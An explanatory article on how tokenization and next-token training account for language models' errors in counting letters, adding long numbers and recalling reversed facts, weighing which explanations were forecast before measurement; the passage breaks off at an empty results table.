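# Language-model failures predicted from tokenization and the training objective: letters, digits and reversed facts

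## How tokens and next-token training work, and what counts as a correct prediction

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these networks on trillions of words, and the products that run on them (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude) answer questions, write programs and do mathematics. For several years these products also failed at tasks that schoolchildren find easy. Many miscounted the letters in a word, some got digits wrong in the middle of a long sum, and some could not state a fact in the opposite order from the one they had learned. Researchers have traced these failures to two design decisions: the models process text in chunks instead of letters, and they are trained to predict the next chunk. Some of these explanations came with predictions whose outcomes can be checked.

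### From text to tokens

A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into chunks, called tokens, before the network receives it. If the tokens were whole words, a model would have to estimate a probability for every word form in every language it handles, as *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) points out. Single letters would keep the list short, but each letter would need its own prediction, and each prediction takes a lot of computation. Nearly all current models compromise by using pieces of words, and the most common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026).

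*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the BPE procedure. BPE starts with single characters (strictly, bytes). It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large sample of text, makes the most frequent pair a new token, and replaces that pair throughout the sample. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the designers fixed in advance. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

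In an invented sample, "raw" occurs five times, "straw" three times, "saw" twice and "best" twice. The most common pair is a + w, with ten occurrences, so "aw" becomes a token. The next merges are r + aw, with eight occurrences, which gives "raw", and s + t, with five, which gives "st". If the vocabulary is then full, the tokenizer splits "straw" into "st" and "raw". One more merge would have made "straw" a single token. The merges depend only on how often pairs occur, not on syllables or meaning.

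Real vocabularies are much larger. According to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the paper on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, brought BPE to large language models, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, gives a usual range of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and estimates that most are complete words. Common words therefore tend to stay whole. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) lists "measurement" as one token, "girlfriend" as "girl" and "friend", and "organizing" as "organ" and "izing".

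The standard example is "strawberry". Fu and colleagues report that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry". *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) shows that the older GPT-4 tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717. The network receives these numbers and uses each one to look up a list of learned values. The number 15717 doesn't encode the spelling of "berry", so a model can only have learned from its training text that "berry" contains two r's. To count the r's in the whole word, it then has to add the counts for each token, which are 0 + 1 + 2 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1 + 0 + 2 with GPT-4's.

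The three-way cut holds for the bare word, but in running text a space normally comes first, which popular accounts usually leave out. OpenAI's tokenizers attach that space to the word after it. In the tokenizer that the programmer Simon Willison explored, "The" at the start of a sentence is number 464, while " the", with a leading space and a lowercase t, is 262. The space can also change how a word is split. GPT-4's tokenizer splits a bare "unbelievable" into three tokens but keeps it whole after a space, according to leerob's *Tokenization*. "Strawberry" may well stay whole after a space too. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* describes the word as a single opaque unit, but gives no measurement. The letters stay hidden either way, but anyone who explains a miscount by the particular borders st|raw|berry should check that the question, as typed, produced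 them.

### How tokenizers cut numbers

Before BPE merges anything, most tokenizers split the text at spaces and at the borders between letters, digits and punctuation. Merges cannot cross these splits, so most vocabularies have no single token for "New York" (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). Designers can also use this step to set a rule for splitting numbers.

GPT-3's tokenizer had no fixed rule for splitting numbers. A string of digits became a token if it was frequent enough in the text sample used to build the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse found that nearly all three-digit multiples of ten had their own tokens, but they found no clear pattern among the other three-digit numbers. For example, 710 might be a single token while 711 was split, and two four-digit numbers could be split in different places. Other designers gave every digit its own token, so that 8302080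 becomes 8|3|0|2|0|8|0. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI grouped digits in threes from the left, which gives 830|208|0. Grouping from the right gives 8|302|080, which matches the commas in 8,302,080.

Whether digits are grouped from the left or the right matters for addition. For example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouped from the right, 8|302|080 and 3|529|456 add up to 11|831|536, and each token of the answer depends only on the two tokens covering the same places, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, 8 + 3 = 11. Grouped from the left, 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 add up to 118|315|36, and none of the answer's tokens cover the same places as the tokens in the addends. The first token of the answer covers ten millions to hundred thousands, while the first tokens of the addends cover millions to ten thousands.

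Meister's measures treat groups of three digits from the right as the ideal for arithmetic. Arcee AI's open model Trinity Large groups digits this way, as in 1|234|567. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and Strouse, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added more accurately when commas regrouped their input this way. The grouping in Anthropic's recent models is inferred from token counts. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, used a token-counting service, and the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 fit groups of three from the left.

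| Scheme | Tokens in 8302080 | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges by frequency, no rule for digits | varies with the digits | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, OLMo (2024) | Singh and Strouse |
| One token per digit | 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral; Gemma 2, Qwen3 | Singh and Strouse; Altıntaş and colleagues |
| Threes from the left | 3 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4; GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 | Singh and Strouse; Altıntaş and colleagues |
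| Threes from the left (inferred) | 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Fable 5.1 | Desyatirikov |
| Threes from the right | 3 | Trinity Large | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Several model families have changed how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama went from single digits to a vocabulary with a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and that OpenAI's latest open models have the same. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, went from irregular pieces to mainly three-digit groups in its third generation, while Qwen3 still splits numbers mostly into single digits. A finding about how one version of a model handles digits may therefore not hold for the next version.

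### Predicting the next token

Training gives the network a text, already cut into tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, and scores the probability that the network assigns to each token given the ones before it. The score for the whole text is a sum of logarithms:

log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". GPT-4o splits the bare word "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the terms are log p(st), log p(raw | st) and log p(berry | st, raw). A token contributes 0 to the sum if the network assigns it probability 1, about −0.69 at probability 0.5, and about −4.6 at 0.01. Training adjusts the network's internal values to make the sum over the whole training corpus as large as possible.

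Each term in the formula covers one token rather than one letter, so the tokenizer also determines whether the network must predict a whole group of digits such as 831 at once or only the digit 8.

The formula also works in one direction, predicting each token only from the tokens before it. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper at Norsund is Ida Brekke" (an invented fact). The sum includes the probability of the name given the description, but not of the description given the name, because the name comes last. Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024), in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, contrast this with the masked training used for the older model BERT, in which tokens in the middle of a text are hidden and the network predicts them from the text on both sides. If "lighthouse keeper" were hidden, the network could use the name to predict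 it. A network trained with the one-way formula might still store the fact in a form that works both ways, and whether networks do so has to be tested by experiment.

A language model runs its network once for each token it writes. Each run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass. Every pass goes through the same stack of layers, which limits the computation available for a single token. If a model answers a letter-counting question with only a numeral, it has to finish retrieving the letters in each token and adding up the matches in the pass that produces the numeral.

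A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, spreads the job over many passes. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reproduces two answers by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which was told to count one letter in strings of 30 to 40 a's and b's without tools. The model wrote out each string one letter at a time and put a running count beside each match. Each pass only had to copy a letter or add one to the count, but a single error at any step could make the total wrong. The model correctly counted 27 b's in one string, but it also counted 27 a's in another string that had 26.

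A model that can run code can avoid this difficulty by counting the r's with a few lines of Python, as legoktm shows, though in 2024 the user still had to ask for the program. Testing a model that answers immediately therefore reveals little about how the same model performs when it can reason first or run Python, and any report of a failure rate should include which of these conditions applied.

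### The three failures

The letter failure is a wrong answer about a word's spelling, such as how many r's "strawberry" contains or which letter comes third. The digit failure is a wrong digit in the result of an otherwise sensible calculation, typically the sum of two long numbers. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. For example, a model that correctly completes the sentence about the lighthouse with Ida Brekke's name cannot answer what post she holds.

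In 2026, Barolo wrote that the "strawberry" failure had lasted "until recently". This makes the record more useful because readers can now compare the failure's end with its beginning.

### Grading the predictions

These failures have many proposed explanations. For letter counting alone, Fu and colleagues list three from earlier work: tokens hide the letters, the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates positions in a text to one another) has a limited capacity for counting, and training text contains little letter-by-letter material. Each is consistent with the miscounting, so the miscounting alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

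The claims fall into three grades. A *forecast* is a statement written before anyone had measured the failure. A *derivation* follows from the mechanism and implies something new that a test could contradict, even if the failure was already known. An *after-the-fact explanation* was written once the failure had been measured and implies nothing new that could be tested.

Wrong sums can illustrate after-the-fact explanations, derivations and forecasts. Blaming the tokens for a wrong sum from GPT-3.5 is an explanation after the fact. We can go further by working out how the groups of digits, counted from the left, line up. When two seven-digit numbers have a seven-digit sum, the groups line up, but when the sum has eight digits they do not. Errors should therefore be more common when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. This claim is a derivation because anyone could show it to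 be false by counting the errors in both kinds of problem. It would also have been a forecast if it had been published before anybody had tested a model on long sums.

The grade measures how easily a claim could have been proved wrong when it was made, not whether it is true. A forecast can come true by luck or for a reason other than the one given, and an explanation given after the result was known can still be right. Two further questions help in judging whether a claim is true, and they apply to every case, whatever its grade.

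If tokenization makes letters hard to count, a model's errors should depend on how a word divides into tokens, for instance on whether a repeated letter falls within one token or in two. If the errors depend only on how often the letter occurs, tokenization is less likely to be the cause, even though the theory correctly predicted that models would miscount.

Researchers can test whether a mechanism causes certain errors by changing it and seeing whether the errors change. They can regroup the digits in a question, train a model to predict hidden words instead of next words, or train the same network with another tokenizer. Singh and Strouse called this last option, applied to numbers, the "gold experiment" and thought it beyond academic budgets. They also noted that a tokenizer that packs more text into each token exposes the model to more text for the same number of tokens, so the comparison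 changes both the tokenizer and the amount of text. Altıntaş and colleagues had the same problem when they trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Each model received about 100 billion tokens, but that amounted to anywhere from 100 gigabytes of text, for a byte-by-byte tokenizer, to 477 gigabytes. When they retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text, the differences in robustness between tokenizers remained.

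## Which failures were forecast before they were measured

The earliest known warnings about tokens came from people trying to get poetry out of OpenAI's models. In a LessWrong discussion years later, a commenter claimed to have suggested remedies since 2019, out of concern about the effect of byte-pair encoding (BPE) on GPT-2's poetry and arithmetic. The record from 2019 contains less evidence of this than the claim suggests. The commenter is almost certainly Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher who ran a well-known GPT-2 poetry project that year. A warning from 2019 would predate GPT-3 by a year and the fame of the "strawberry" question by about five.

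### Warnings about the tokenizer, 2019 and 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Branwen retrained its smallest version on about three million lines of verse. Branwen's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019) describes BPE as a convenience because it fits more of a poem into the limited text the model can process at once. Branwen credited the retrained model with some rhyming and listed many possible improvements, including larger networks, more poems, smarter ways of picking the next word and other training objectives, but not a change of tokenizer. Branwen suspected that next-token training was the obstacle to rhyme, because a rhyme belongs to the poem as a whole and a score given one word at a time can't reward it.

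Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), a blog post about the same experiments, offered another diagnosis. After a prompt from Alexander Pope, who rhymed strictly in couplets, GPT-2 wrote a first couplet in perfect Pope style and then produced gibberish. The blogger concluded that the model could rhyme well enough but had trouble keeping up "the will to rhyme".

In the GPT-2 period, the blogger nostalgebraist criticized the tokenizer in *bpe blues* because capitals and spaces changed a word's tokens. In the middle of a sentence, "farther" was a single token. At the start of a sentence it became "F", "art" and "her", so the model had to output "F" before the rest of the word was determined. nostalgebraist suspected that this was why GPT-2's writing in capitals was so incoherent, and wondered how much a better tokenizer would improve the model's writing. The post makes no predictions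 about spelling or arithmetic.

Branwen had read that post at the time, and later recalled being unsure what to make of it because GPT-2 was bad at so many things that its poor rhymes might have had nothing to do with tokens. The record for 2019 therefore contains a suspicion that Branwen kept in mind, but no published claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

The claims became specific after OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, in a paper on 28 May 2020. Branwen experimented with GPT-3 in June, and *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, linked to the results on 15 July. Branwen had found GPT-3 far better than GPT-2 at parody, satire and dialogue, but only a little better at rhymes, puns, anagrams, acrostics and arithmetic, which all depend on the characters inside words and numbers. Two words that rhyme may share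 no tokens, so a model that never receives the letters has to learn each rhyming pair as a separate fact.

Branwen argued that if tokenization was why GPT-3 rhymed badly, no prompt wording would make it rhyme fluently, and training larger models would bring "only minor improvements". Giving each character its own token in the input, however, should help immediately. Branwen found that GPT-3 did solve anagrams more often when spaces separated the letters. Adding commas to long numbers helped it with sums, which another user, Matt Brockman, confirmed over thousands of examples.

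OpenAI's own paper had already reported that GPT-3 did poorly at adding longer numbers and unscrambling most words, so Branwen was explaining weaknesses that others had measured some weeks before. The argument still counts as a derivation because it implied things that nobody had yet checked. It also came before some of the letter tests, including those in LMentry, a benchmark that Avia Efrat and colleagues published in 2022. LMentry consists of elementary language tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word or picking out words that sound alike. GPT-3 models scored poorly on it. Efrat and colleagues called for an explanation, and Branwen replied that the tokenizer already provided one.

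The exact dates are less certain than they appear here. Branwen has kept revising the GPT-3 notes, which now discuss models released as late as 2023. The July 2020 thread shows that the notes existed by then, but any particular sentence may have been added later.

Some of the evidence also fits other explanations. Branwen acknowledged that commas might improve GPT-3's sums by making them resemble better training text, since people tend to write commas when they set out calculations carefully. The claim about rhyme has less support than the others. Branwen tried several formats that exposed sounds or letters, including the International Phonetic Alphabet, but none produced the large improvement seen with anagrams and sums. This may only mean that a model trained on ordinary tokens can't use phonetic spelling in a prompt. One online commenter instead attributed the difficulty with rhyme to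 generating one token at a time, because a model that can't go back will do badly wherever a single bad choice spoils the line.

Branwen's prediction that larger models would bring "only minor improvements" in rhyme fits the result from DeepMind's Gopher, which also used subword tokens and failed to write rhyming verse despite having 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The same prediction would have been wrong for spelling. In a study of how image generators draw text, Liu and colleagues found that sufficiently large models can learn to spell robustly from web text without ever receiving single characters, although the smaller text models inside the image generators of the time lacked basic spelling knowledge. Branwen had expected some gradual gain from memorization, and a token's spelling is one fact to memorize, whereas rhymes hold between pairs of words.

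After GPT-3's release, nostalgebraist examined how every number from 0 to 9999 was tokenized when it followed a space, in a second post called *bpe blues +*. All one-digit and two-digit numbers were single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% were one token and 55% were two, split after either the first digit (4|95) or the second (48|5). Round four-digit numbers were tokenized inconsistently too, with 2500 as a single token, 3500 as 35|00 and 4500 as 4|500. To add numbers column by column, a network would first have to memorize which columns each token covers.

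nostalgebraist thought this made arithmetic look harder for GPT, but hesitated to go further. Tokenization had looked just as limiting for words, and GPT had coped with words remarkably well, so perhaps it didn't matter for numbers either. The post names a test, which was to train a GPT from scratch with a better tokenizer, and adds that a failure to improve would itself be surprising. This is a clear statement of what was at stake, but it isn't a forecast. It has no error rate and doesn't identify the sums or the digits that should go wrong, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores were already public.

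### Errors predicted from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) first made predictions and then built experiments to test them. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from those before it. They borrowed their method from cognitive science and biology, where researchers explain an animal's abilities by the problem it had to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers hide thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on hidden food. Traits that suited an old problem can also cause trouble in a new one. The human spine evolved from one suited to walking on four legs, which is one reason why people, who walk on two, get back pain.

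To predict internet text well, a language model has to learn which texts are common and which are rare. The model uses the same machinery to decode a cipher, so a bias toward likely text could affect its answer, even though the correct answer doesn't depend on how likely the hidden sentence is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network decodes a cipher imperfectly, so the letters favour the correct word over a wrong one by only 3 to 1, and that the wrong word is ten times as common in that position. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 3 for the wrong word. With perfect decoding, the letters would rule out the wrong word however common it was. Probability should therefore cause the most errors where the network's calculation is already uncertain.

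McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, better when the correct answer was likely text, and better when the input was likely text. They expected the input to matter less than the answer. To test this they gave eleven tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which was a reasoning model, and compared versions that differed in how common they were. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

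| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or likely case | Accuracy, rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, a word game that moves opening consonants to the end | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding sentences in the cipher rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is more than a hundred times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, though the two are equally easy to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English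 and starts with the right letter, as one would expect if the model falls back on likely text when it fails to decode.

A pair of calculations follows the same pattern. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Both calculations use the same operations on the same starting number, but only the first formula is common on the web.

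For counting letters, this account predicts different errors from the tokenization account. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, then also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 is much more frequent in ordinary text than 29, so McCoy and colleagues classed 29 as the unlikely answer. Tokenization alone doesn't predict that errors will drift towards common numbers. The cipher results also help separate the two explanations. Encoded text breaks into odd tokens whatever sentence it hides, which could explain why ciphers are hard in general, but accuracy fell from 51% to 13% when the hidden sentence was less likely. Both mechanisms can contribute, and McCoy and colleagues include sensitivity to tokenization in their longer list of effects.

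These are stronger forecasts than anything written about GPT-3's tokens because they give the direction of each effect and rank two of the effects by strength, though they don't give sizes. Since the predictions and results appeared in the same paper, readers have to trust McCoy and colleagues that the predictions came first. The researchers also chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, because a model that gets everything right can't reveal what makes a task harder. The percentages therefore don't measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

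The analysis covers only the first phase of training, next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues left the next phase, in which companies train models to follow instructions, for later work. They assumed that the much longer first phase does more to shape a model. This assumption is less secure for reasoning models, which are further trained to solve problems.

### The same predictions on a reasoning model

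In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the preview on part of their earlier collection of tasks. The model reasoned without running code. Users couldn't read its chain of thought, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it contained, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

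o1 was still much more accurate when the answer was likely. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ran from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4 scored far lower, at 13% and 51%, but o1's gap between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller. The same tendency appeared in Pig Latin, in reversing lists of words, and in swapping each article with the word before it. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens on examples with unlikely answers.

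o1 still did better on common tasks than on rare ones, but the difference was not apparent at first. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores that high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", and so had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it had to decode a shift cipher, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, unless the hidden sentence was very likely.

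On acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version of the task than for the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three types of task, it used almost the same number of tokens for both versions.

McCoy and colleagues regard these results as support for their approach. Training on reasoning should make a model good at step-by-step tasks, and training on next-word prediction should leave it sensitive to probability. o1 showed both. This argument is weaker than the 2023 argument because they had allowed in advance that o1 might either keep the old effects or escape them. Either result would have been consistent with the theory that a model's behaviour depends on all its training. The o1 study is therefore more useful as evidence that the effects can persist than as a second successful forecast.

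They suggest two ways in which the effects could survive. The model may favour likely text while it writes its chain of thought, since Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) had earlier found probability effects in readable chains of thought. Or it may compare several lines of reasoning and select the one whose answer looks most plausible. As a remedy, they propose adding components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python.

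The o1 preview is now two years old, and its accuracies are not a reliable guide to those of current reasoning models. Its token counts suggest a way to test later models. If a model gets both the common and rare versions of a task right every time, accuracy can't show a difference between them, but the theory still implies that the rare version will often take more reasoning tokens.

### The reversal curse

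No one is known to have forecast the reversal curse. The first sign came in August 2023, when Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for estimating how much a training passage affects a model's output. Passages that stated a fact in the same order as the output had a strong influence, but those that stated it in the reverse order had almost none. In September Lukas Berglund and colleagues published the experiments that gave the failure its name, and called it a "surprising failure of generalization". Days later Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported the same weakness in models they had trained from scratch on invented biographies.

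*Embers of Autoregression* came out in that same month and asked in general terms what next-word prediction does to a model. Its list of eleven effects includes social biases, idiosyncratic memorization and the inability to revise text already written, but has no entry for reversed facts. (The reversal task in its experiments is about putting a list of words in the opposite order.)

Many researchers could reasonably have expected a large network to store facts in a form that works both ways, as people mostly do, even though the one-way training formula makes the argument against this look easy in hindsight. Three groups arrived at the result by different methods within about two months, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment, though their agreement doesn't make it a prediction.

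### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much broader forecast from the same starting point. Each token that a model writes has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

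With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models of this kind would inevitably drift away from correct answers, and that only a major redesign could fix them.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are disputed. Many tokens in an answer could be replaced without making it wrong. A model may also correct an error a few lines later, leaving the final answer right. Errors tend to cluster at difficult steps, so a long answer with two hard decisions may be more likely to be correct than a short one with five. The value of *e* isn't fixed either, and at one error per 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 99% chance of being correct.

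The formula can fit almost any single accuracy if *e* is chosen to match, so testing it requires results from the same model on the same kind of task at several lengths. If the formula holds, a model that is right 90% of the time at one length should be right 81% of the time at twice that length and 66% at four times. Long addition suits such a test because each digit of the answer can be checked separately.

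The results for o1 count against the simplest reading of LeCun's argument, that every additional token is another chance to fail. The model wrote long chains of thought before answering, yet did better than earlier models on many of these tasks. It used more tokens on the examples it found harder, but probably because difficulty lengthened the reasoning, not because length caused the errors. LeCun's argument still applies to tasks in which each step depends on the last and nothing prompts a check, such as keeping a running count along a string of letters. But the formula cannot support his much broader forecast that the whole design would fail.

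| Failure | Earliest known forecast | First measurement | How specific the forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: rhyme, anagrams, spelling | Branwen, mid-2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, May 2020, for unscrambling; Efrat and colleagues, 2022, for first letters and similar sounds | Named the tasks, the cause and a remedy; no error rates |
| Wrong digits in sums | None before the first tests; nostalgebraist and Branwen derived the difficulty from tokens after GPT-3's release | OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Irregular tokens should hurt and commas should help; nothing on which digits would be wrong |
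| Rare tasks, unlikely answers, unlikely inputs | McCoy and colleagues, September 2023 | The same paper | Direction of each effect, and a weaker effect for inputs; no sizes |
| Reversed facts | None known | Grosse and colleagues, August 2023; Berglund and colleagues, September 2023 | No forecast |
| Accuracy that collapses with length | LeCun, March 2023 | Varies by task; McCoy and colleagues (2024) bears on it indirectly | An exact formula with an unspecified error rate |

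## What the mathematics of tokens and training implies

The arithmetic of tokens and the training formula are simple enough to check, and they don't make any of these three failures inevitable. Explanations of the failures often treat a task that is hard for a language model as one it can't do. To count letters, a network has to learn the spelling of its tokens. To write sums from the left, it has to anticipate carries. To recall facts in both directions, it needs a connection that training on ordinary text may never create.

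### Counting letters by adding up tokens

With GPT-4o's tokens, the r's in "strawberry" come to 0 + 1 + 2. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves the general rule. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the tokens of a text, κ(z) the characters that a token stands for, and #ₐ the number of times the character *a* occurs. If joining the tokens' characters end to end gives back the text, then

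#ₐ(text) = #ₐ(κ(z₁)) + #ₐ(κ(z₂)) + … + #ₐ(κ(zₙ))

The proof takes one step because each occurrence of the letter lies inside exactly one token. Boman limits the rule to ASCII characters, which include the unaccented English letters. BPE works on bytes, and a character such as "é" takes more than one byte, so a token boundary can split it.

A tokenizer's vocabulary is finite, so a finite table could hold every letter count that the rule requires. For 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table has 5.2 million entries, most of them zero. Even a small current language model has hundreds of millions of adjustable values, which is enough to store it. Answering questions about a letter's position requires a larger but still finite table that holds the full spelling of each token. To find the third letter of "strawberry", for example, a network has to encode that "st" has two letters and that "raw"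 begins with r.

The common explanation that models miscount because they receive tokens rather than letters is right about the input, but this doesn't make counting impossible. A given network may or may not have learned the spelling of its tokens and be able to look up the letter counts and add them in a single forward pass. Boman warns that a proof of what an architecture could compute doesn't show what a particular model has learned, and that a wrong answer from that model doesn't establish a limit of the architecture. The lack of an explicit counting loop doesn't rule out counting either, since earlier work found that transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) can replace step-by-step procedures with shallow shortcuts.

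Boman derives three hypotheses that experiments could contradict:

- Accuracy should change when the same word reaches a model in different tokens, for instance as st|raw|berry in one test and str|aw|berry in another.
- Accuracy should fall as strings get longer or the letter occurs more often, even among equally familiar strings with the same number of tokens.
- A correct letter-by-letter spelling placed before the answer should help, and errors planted in that spelling should hurt.

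Boman measures each effect as the error rate under normal conditions minus the error rate after a change. If a model miscounts the letters in 40% of words when they are split into their usual tokens and 15% when they are split differently (invented figures), the difference is 0.25. A positive difference shows that the change helps, but not that the tokenizer is the only cause of the errors, because any change to the input also changes everything the network computes afterwards.

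The first hypothesis is the hardest to test cleanly. Typing "s t r a w b e r r y" gives the model single letters, but it also changes the text by adding spaces. A stricter test would feed the model an unusual sequence of token numbers that still decodes to exactly "strawberry", but only some models can be run that way. The third hypothesis also needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length, because extra text gives the network more positions to compute with.

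All three hypotheses are derivations. Boman reports no results, only that experiments are under way.

### Why groups of digits slip out of line

To see why the tokens of 8302080 + 3529456 slip out of line, take the groups 830|208|0 and 352|945|6 and add them from the right:

- 0 + 6 = 6
- 208 + 945 = 1153, so write 153 and carry 1
- 830 + 352 + 1 = 1183

Joined together, the groups 1183|153|6 give the correct answer, 11831536. But the first group has four digits and the tokenizer allows at most three, so the model has to write 118|315|36 instead. The 3 in the token 315 comes from the end of one group sum and the 15 from the start of the next, so no single pair of input tokens determines it.

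If the first number is 1302080, the sum is 4831536 and the problem disappears. The groups 130|208|0 and 352|945|6 add up to 483|153|6, which is also how the tokenizer splits the answer.

When two numbers of more than three digits are grouped into threes from the left, their tokens line up exactly when their lengths leave the same remainder after division by three. A four-digit number therefore lines up with a seven-digit number but not with a six-digit one. For example, 1234 becomes 123|4, whose last token covers only the units, while 567890 becomes 567|890, whose last token covers hundreds, tens and units.

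This means a network can't always add two numbers by adding the tokens in matching positions and passing on the carries. That method works at every length when digits are grouped from the right, but only at some lengths when they are grouped from the left. A network could still learn a separate procedure for each possible misalignment, and there are few of these because dividing a length by three can leave only three remainders. If it hasn't learned them all, its errors should cluster at particular combinations of lengths, regardless of the digits in the numbers.

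### Writing the first digit before working out the carries

Grouping digits from the right solves the alignment problem, but a language model still writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, whereas people add from right to left because carries move in that direction. A carry can change every digit of the answer, including the first. For example, 555 + 444 = 999, but changing the last digit of the second number gives 555 + 445 = 1000.

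Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the procedure out column by column. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry coming into it, with c₀ = 0. Then

Tᵢ = tᵢ + cᵢ

digit of the answer in column i = the last digit of Tᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ / 10, rounded down

In a sum of two numbers, each carry is either 0 or 1. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does. A column whose digits add up to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. Finding the carry into a column therefore requires checking the columns to its right, one by one, until the digits of one add up to something other than 9. In 555 + 444, the digits of every column add up to 9, so the search continues to the rightmost column.

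When two numbers are added, a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. Long runs of these columns are rare in random sums. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time, and looking two columns ahead is enough 99% of the time. A network could do well with a short lookahead and fail only on a small, recognisable class of sums.

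Baeumel and colleagues proposed that language models add numbers by looking one column ahead, and guess when that column adds up to 9. For 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the hundreds digit of the answer must be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so looking one column ahead doesn't determine whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4. The correct sum is 402.

They arrived at this idea by training probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activations. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit per token, on sums of three-digit numbers, without a chain of thought. While each model was producing the hundreds digit, the probes recovered the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time from any layer, compared with 10% for a random guess. The probes recovered the tens digit noticeably more often.

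The researchers then built five sets of 100 sums, one for each way in which carries can affect the hundreds digit. The table gives the models' accuracy on that digit:

| Carries in the sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
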